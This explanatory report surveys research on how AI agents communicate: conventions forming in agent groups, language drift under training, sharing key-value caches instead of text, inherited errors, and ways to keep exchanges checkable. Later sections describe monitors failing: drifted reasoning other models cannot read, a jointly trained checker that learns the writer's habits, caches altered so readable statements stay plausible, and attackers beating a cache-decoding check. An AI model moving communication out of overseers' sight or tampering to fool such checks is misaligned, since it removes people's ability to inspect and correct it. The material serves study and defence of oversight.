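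Groups running on different models might settle on different words. When choosing between "her" and "his", groups running on Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his", although individual agents had nearly the same preferences across all four models. Each group ran on a single model, so the study doesn't show what a mixed group would do.

Agents may also follow a majority when they gain nothing by it. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, studied whether groups of agents agree on arbitrary choices. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* describes how agents chose between two meaningless options after seeing all the others' choices. The agents had no memory, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority, but most models still tended to adopt the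 more popular option. Llama 3 70B agents could reach agreement in groups of up to about 30, GPT-4o agents in groups of up to about 80, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents in a group of 1,000, the largest tested.

These choices had no right answer, so a convention was not a mistake. Flint and colleagues stress that the biases they measured are internal to the game, not departures from human values. On a question with a right answer, evidence could pull agents away from the majority, though in the debate experiments it often did not. In the naming games, a group could also have a systematic preference that none of its members showed alone, so testing each agent separately is not enough.

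### When agents train together

Bouchacourt and Baroni's result doesn't apply directly to most AI agents in use today. Their networks were small, began with no language and changed their weights in response to each other. Deployed agents usually exchange messages in a human language while their weights stay fixed. They can form a convention in memory, as in the naming game, but they lose it when that memory is erased. The convention doesn't change the internal representations they learned from human text.

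The result is more likely to carry over if developers train agents together and reward them for succeeding as a team. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) studied a sender that had already learned to write English captions for pictures and then learned from a receiver's success in the referential game. They explain that this reward changes the same weights that hold the sender's knowledge of English, so the sender forgets some of it and its words drift from their usual meanings.

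They suggest two ways to limit this. One is to train the receiver on human captions first and then keep its weights fixed, so that it can't adapt to the sender's private use of words. The sender could still learn whatever works on that receiver, even if it would mislead a person. The other is to fix the part of the sender that writes captions and let it learn only which of 20 candidate captions to send. Senders trained this way communicated better with people than senders trained with the other methods they tested.

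Modern language models can drift as well, even when they train alone. Sullivan and Koller (2026) proved in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that rewarding a model only for a correct final answer puts no limit on how far its written reasoning can move from human language, because the reward doesn't depend on the wording. Training on examples of reasoning does set a limit. In their experiments, drift appeared mainly when a model had to learn a kind of task it couldn't already do.

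Training runs drifted in different ways even when they started from the same model and used the same data. Sullivan and Koller warn that one model may therefore be unable to follow another's reasoning well enough to monitor it. A checker trained alongside the model it checks could learn to read that model's reasoning. But if their reward depends only on joint success, they could end up like the sender and receiver, which understood each other through a code that carried little information about the pictures.

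What the reward measures is therefore crucial. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a language model that check each other's work. They rewarded verdicts based on the evidence behind them, which almost eliminated the approval of unchecked work.

Developers who train a writer and a checker together could adapt the noise test by giving the checker work in the writer's usual style but with the facts scrambled. They could also have a model that took no part in the training judge the same work. If the jointly trained checker approves much more of the scrambled work than the outside model does, the checker has probably learned to recognise the writer's habits instead of correct answers.

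## Agents that pass internal states instead of words

The networks in the referential games had to invent a code because they started without a language. Language models can also communicate without words, by passing each other the numbers they compute as they read. Researchers call this latent communication. The models don't have to write or read messages, but the receiver starts from the sender's interpretation of the evidence, which may already contain a mistake.

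### What a model stores as it reads

Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It uses them to bring in information from earlier in the text:

1. It compares the newest token's query with the key of every token so far. This gives each token a score for how relevant it is.
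2. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. A token with score s gets a weight in proportion to e^s.
3. It averages the tokens' values using these weights, and uses the result to update what it has computed for the newest token.

Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 0. Their weights are e² / (e² + 1) = 0.88 and 0.12. If their values start with 10 and 50, respectively, the weighted average of those first numbers is 0.88 × 10 + 0.12 × 50 = 14.8.

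The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the model stores them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, each with eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers per token (Khare, 2026, *Think Before You Speak*). At two bytes per number, the cache takes up about 147,000 bytes per token, or 5.9 gigabytes for a document of 40,000 tokens.

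Beyond the first layer, a token's key and value also depend on the text before it, so those for "bank" differ after "river" and after "savings". A cache therefore contains an interpretation of the text as well as the text itself.

### Continuing from another agent's cache

*Agent Primitives* (Jin, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) explains how one agent can reuse another's cache. Agent A reads a document and may write some reasoning, while agent B reads only its own instructions. At each layer, the software attaches A's cached keys and values to B's. It also adjusts A's keys, which encode each token's position, so that A's text appears to follow B's instructions. B can then write its answer as if it had read A's text.

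Passing internal states is simplest when both agents are copies of one model, because B can use A's numbers directly. Jin, Kuang and colleagues used only such copies. Even then, using A's cache only approximates B reading the same text, because A computed the cache after its own instructions and B would have computed slightly different numbers after B's.

Agents can also pass on other internal states. Liu (2026), in the survey *Beyond Tokens*, compares 18 works by what the sender passes on, which of the receiver's layers it goes to, and how the receiver combines it with its own state. Four of them illustrate the range:

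| System | What the sender passes on | How the receiver uses it |
|---|---|---|
| CIPHER | An average of word vectors, weighted by how likely the sender was to choose each word | As extra input |
| Interlat | Hidden states, the output of a layer for each token | As extra input |
| LatentMAS | The whole cache | Attached to its own cache |
| Cache-to-Cache | A cache that a trained network has translated | Merged with its own cache |

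In LatentMAS, the sender can also reason without words by feeding its last layer's output back in as the next input. Twelve of the 18 works assume that both agents run on the same model.

### Translating between different models

Two models' caches can have the same shape without being interchangeable. Khare swapped caches between Qwen3 models of different sizes after both had read the same question. On a science test, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 87.0% with its own cache and 83.5% with the 8-billion-parameter model's. The 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 91.2% to 39.2% when it used the 4-billion-parameter model's cache. Swaps between two smaller models reduced accuracy to about 25%, the score expected from guessing.

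Blending the caches worked better. With the best mixture for each test, the 4-billion-parameter model scored higher on all four tests than either model did alone. But when the smaller model sent to the larger one, a short written hint helped more than a blended cache.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, trained a translator that works between models of different sizes and families:

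1. It removes the position information from the sender's keys.
2. It matches each of the receiver's layers to a sender layer at a similar relative depth.
3. A small network converts each group of keys and values into the receiver's form, and a learned weight sets how much that group counts.
4. It adds position information in the receiver's format.

Training has two phases. In the first, both models read the same text, and the translator learns to turn the sender's cache into the one the receiver computed from that text. In the second, the translator learns to produce caches that lead the receiver to good answers.

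The researchers tested six pairings of Qwen3 models. When both agents saw the question, translated caches beat text messages for every pairing on all three benchmarks used in training. When only the sender saw the question, translated caches beat both text and Cache-to-Cache in 33 of 36 combinations of pairing and benchmark. Caches translated from a Mistral model to a Qwen model also beat text on the three training benchmarks. Some of these gains may come from training on the same kinds of question rather than from the cache.

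A translator like this could preserve some independence between a sender and a checker. If the first phase worked perfectly, the receiver would end up with its own interpretation of the text instead of the sender's. This is an inference from the design, because Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy but not whether the two models made the same mistakes.

### Faster teams and better answers

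Jin, Kuang and colleagues report that teams built from their cache-sharing components used about a quarter to a third of the tokens and time of text-based teams. The teams were also more accurate than single agents, but they had other advantages, such as an organiser that chose a structure for each question.

A narrower test compared passing text with passing the cache. One copy of Qwen3-8B passed its reasoning on 100 school maths problems to another copy, with stray sentences from other problems mixed in. With three stray sentences, the second copy solved 73% of the problems from text and all of them from the cache. With 25, it solved 40% from text and 77% from the cache.

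When documents are long, full caches can be too large for the receiving agent. In *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack* (Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026), three agents read different Wikipedia pages, at least 40,000 tokens each, and reported to a fourth. With Qwen3-8B, the three full caches left the fourth agent no room to answer, so the researchers used the question to select the most relevant parts of each sender's text. Sending a quarter of the tokens gave 55.3% accuracy on 50 questions, compared with 40.7% for written reports. With all 50 questions submitted at once, the median time to an answer was 192 seconds, down from 612 with written reports.

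In this method, the receiver doesn't take over the sender's keys and values. It gets selected pieces of the source, in a form equivalent to the original tokens, and computes its own cache from them. Part of the improvement may therefore come from seeing original passages instead of another agent's summary. For checking, this is a real advantage, because the sender can leave out an important passage but can't pass on a misreading of the passages it sends. (The sender's wordless reasoning steps, which the method can also transmit, are an exception.)

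### When the cache itself does the work

A team that shares caches may do better for reasons unrelated to what the caches contain. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested this in August 2026 by replacing the cache in LatentMAS just before the receiver used it. In one set of tests, only the sender saw the necessary facts, a list of four made-up names, each with a made-up signal word. The receiver had to say which name went with a given word. In the other set, the receiver had an ordinary benchmark question that it could solve alone. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

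| What the receiver got | Private facts | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| The right cache | 100% | 75.2% |
| The cache from another question | 11.1% | 74.8% |
| The cache from a list without the answer | 24.3% | – |
| A cache of zeros | 1.8% | 60.5% |
| Random numbers with the same average and spread | – | 0% |

The cache clearly can carry facts, but on the medical questions, a cache from the wrong question worked about as well as one from the right question. The receiver apparently needed only a well-formed cache. Replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, and without the other controls, that drop would have suggested that the receiver relied on the sender's reasoning.

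Cheng and colleagues found much the same on school maths and science questions. In all seven combinations of Qwen3 model and benchmark, their results statistically ruled out the right cache beating a mismatched one by 2.8 points or more, the gain LatentMAS's developers had reported over text. One combination did show an advantage of 1.5 points.

Other systems passed on much less. With KVComm, which sends only some layers, the right cache beat a mismatched one by about 9 points on the private facts. With Cache-to-Cache, there was no detectable difference, possibly because it was designed for models that both read the same input.

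In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) ran a smaller audit of LatentMAS. On 60 competition maths problems, the sender's cache raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15 points, but 8.3 points of that gain remained when the cache came from a different problem. On school maths, a cache that the receiver generated for itself with the same amount of computation did at least as well as the sender's, so a second agent added no measurable benefit.

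If a receiver makes little use of what the sender worked out, it may not inherit many of the sender's mistakes. Equal accuracy doesn't prove this, because errors gained and lost could cancel out. The risk is greater when the receiver depends on the sender for evidence, because it then has nothing to check the sender against. In the private-facts test, a receiver with a mismatched cache gave the letter that was correct for the other question about 64% of the time, compared with 21% to 23% when the cache came from a list that couldn't answer the question.

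### Mistakes that arrive ready-made

*Draft-KV* comes closest to measuring inherited errors. *Draft-KV* (2026) compares two ways of giving a receiver the same draft answer, as a cache and as text. On MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, the results were:

| | Draft as cache | Draft as text |
|---|---|---|
| Sender wrong, receiver right | 13.8% of the sender's wrong answers | 11.0% |
| Sender right, receiver wrong | 2.8% of the sender's right answers | 9.0% |

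When the sender was wrong, the receiver was therefore also wrong 86% of the time with the cache and 89% with text. The paper's overall accuracy figures imply that the sender was wrong on about 38% of questions, which puts the correlation between the two agents' errors at about 0.85 with the cache and 0.80 with text. The cache made the receiver more accurate, mainly because the receiver abandoned fewer right answers, but the receiver still corrected few of the sender's errors.

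The receiver would probably have made some of these shared errors anyway. But the message clearly had a large influence. When the researchers swapped in the cache from another question, 62% of the receiver's right answers became wrong.

A better test would give the receiver its own evidence and compare its answers with and without the message. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for text in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*. They gave five models passages or data that let them answer on their own, then added another agent's draft. The draft overturned 297 (11%) of 2,667 answers that the models usually got right without it, and 32% in the worst combination of model and benchmark. In 77 of 82 cases they examined, the receiver adopted the sender's wrong answer.

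Telling the receiver to put the evidence first did not reduce the damage. Having it answer before it saw the draft did not help either, because it still changed its answer afterwards. Discarding every draft would not solve the problem, since removing correct drafts lowered scores by more than 20 points.

Misreadings may pass through caches in the same way, but this is an inference. The effect could be stronger than with text, because a cache contains the sender's interpretation of each passage as well as its conclusion. However, the smaller loss of right answers in *Draft-KV* suggests that caches could be less misleading in some respects. Repeating Gong and colleagues' experiment with caches would help settle this.

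One of Jin, Kuang and colleagues' components is a critic that works directly from a solver's cache and has to run on the same model as the solver, which adds to the problem. Even when it works from the source, a checker from the same model family as the model it checks tends to miss more errors than an equally accurate checker from another family. A copy that starts from the solver's cache also loses the chance to read the problem again and interpret it differently.

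### Judges that reuse what others have read

A judge that compares several answers can save time by reusing the caches that the agents produced while writing them. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When KV Cache Reuse Fails in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether this changes its verdict. A small Llama model chose among four answers to each question, which other copies had written in turn and the researchers had put in random order. The table compares a full reading with a method that reuses about a third to a half of the cached answers and adjusts them to their new context:

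| Test | Accuracy, full reading | Accuracy, reused caches | Judge chose the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 44.4% | 39.9% | 39.9% |
| School maths | 70.5% | 63.8% | 51.8% |
| Programming | 31.7% | 49.7% | 21.7% |

Two random choices among four answers would match 25% of the time. On programming, the judge became more accurate but hardly ever chose the same answer as before. Several answers may be right, so a changed choice is not necessarily a mistake, but it matters if the choice determines which agent to trust.

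Liang and colleagues trace the problem to missing comparisons between answers. When a judge reads four answers in full, what it stores for the fourth reflects the first three. When it reuses the agents' caches instead, some of these connections are missing because each cache comes from a different context.

### Keeping something people can read

When agents exchange caches, people and monitoring programs that read text no longer have written messages to inspect. Liu recommends keeping text for final answers and anything that needs human oversight. For agents that don't fully trust each other, the survey suggests sending a short readable statement with the cache and having the system link the two.

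In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) built such a hybrid for 65 tasks adapted from HiddenBench, where each agent holds part of the evidence. An agent's cache includes the facts that only it was given, whether or not it treats them as important. With Qwen3-4B, the hybrid got 33.8% of answers exactly right, compared with 23.1% for text alone. The difference is only seven tasks, and both scores are low.

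When Brito and Baquero altered the caches but left the readable statements plausible, a verifier that read only the statements missed the change. Screening for unusual numbers caught crude alterations but not ones designed to look normal.

Cryptographic signatures worked much better against tampering in transit. They accepted all 774 untouched caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. *KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) instead hides a faint pattern in the cache that only someone with a secret key can verify. This check worked in all 1,500 handovers tested, with no false alarms. These methods can show that a cache came from the expected agent and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the agent understood what it read.

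Another approach is to decode the cache. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, trained a small model to recover facts from a cache and compare them with the sender's public statement. In a test with invented facts, it detected 93.1% of substituted caches and raised a false alarm on 5.1% of genuine ones. If one cache in a hundred were substituted, checking 1,000 would produce about nine correct alarms and 50 false ones. Attackers who knew how the check worked succeeded in about 70% of attempts.

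Even a perfect version would test only whether the cache and the statement agree. Wang and colleagues note that the two can agree when the sender's final answer is wrong. The agent that reversed the byte order in the wolfSSL specification would have produced a cache and a statement with the same mistake, and both would have passed. A checker would have to read the specification itself to catch the mistake.
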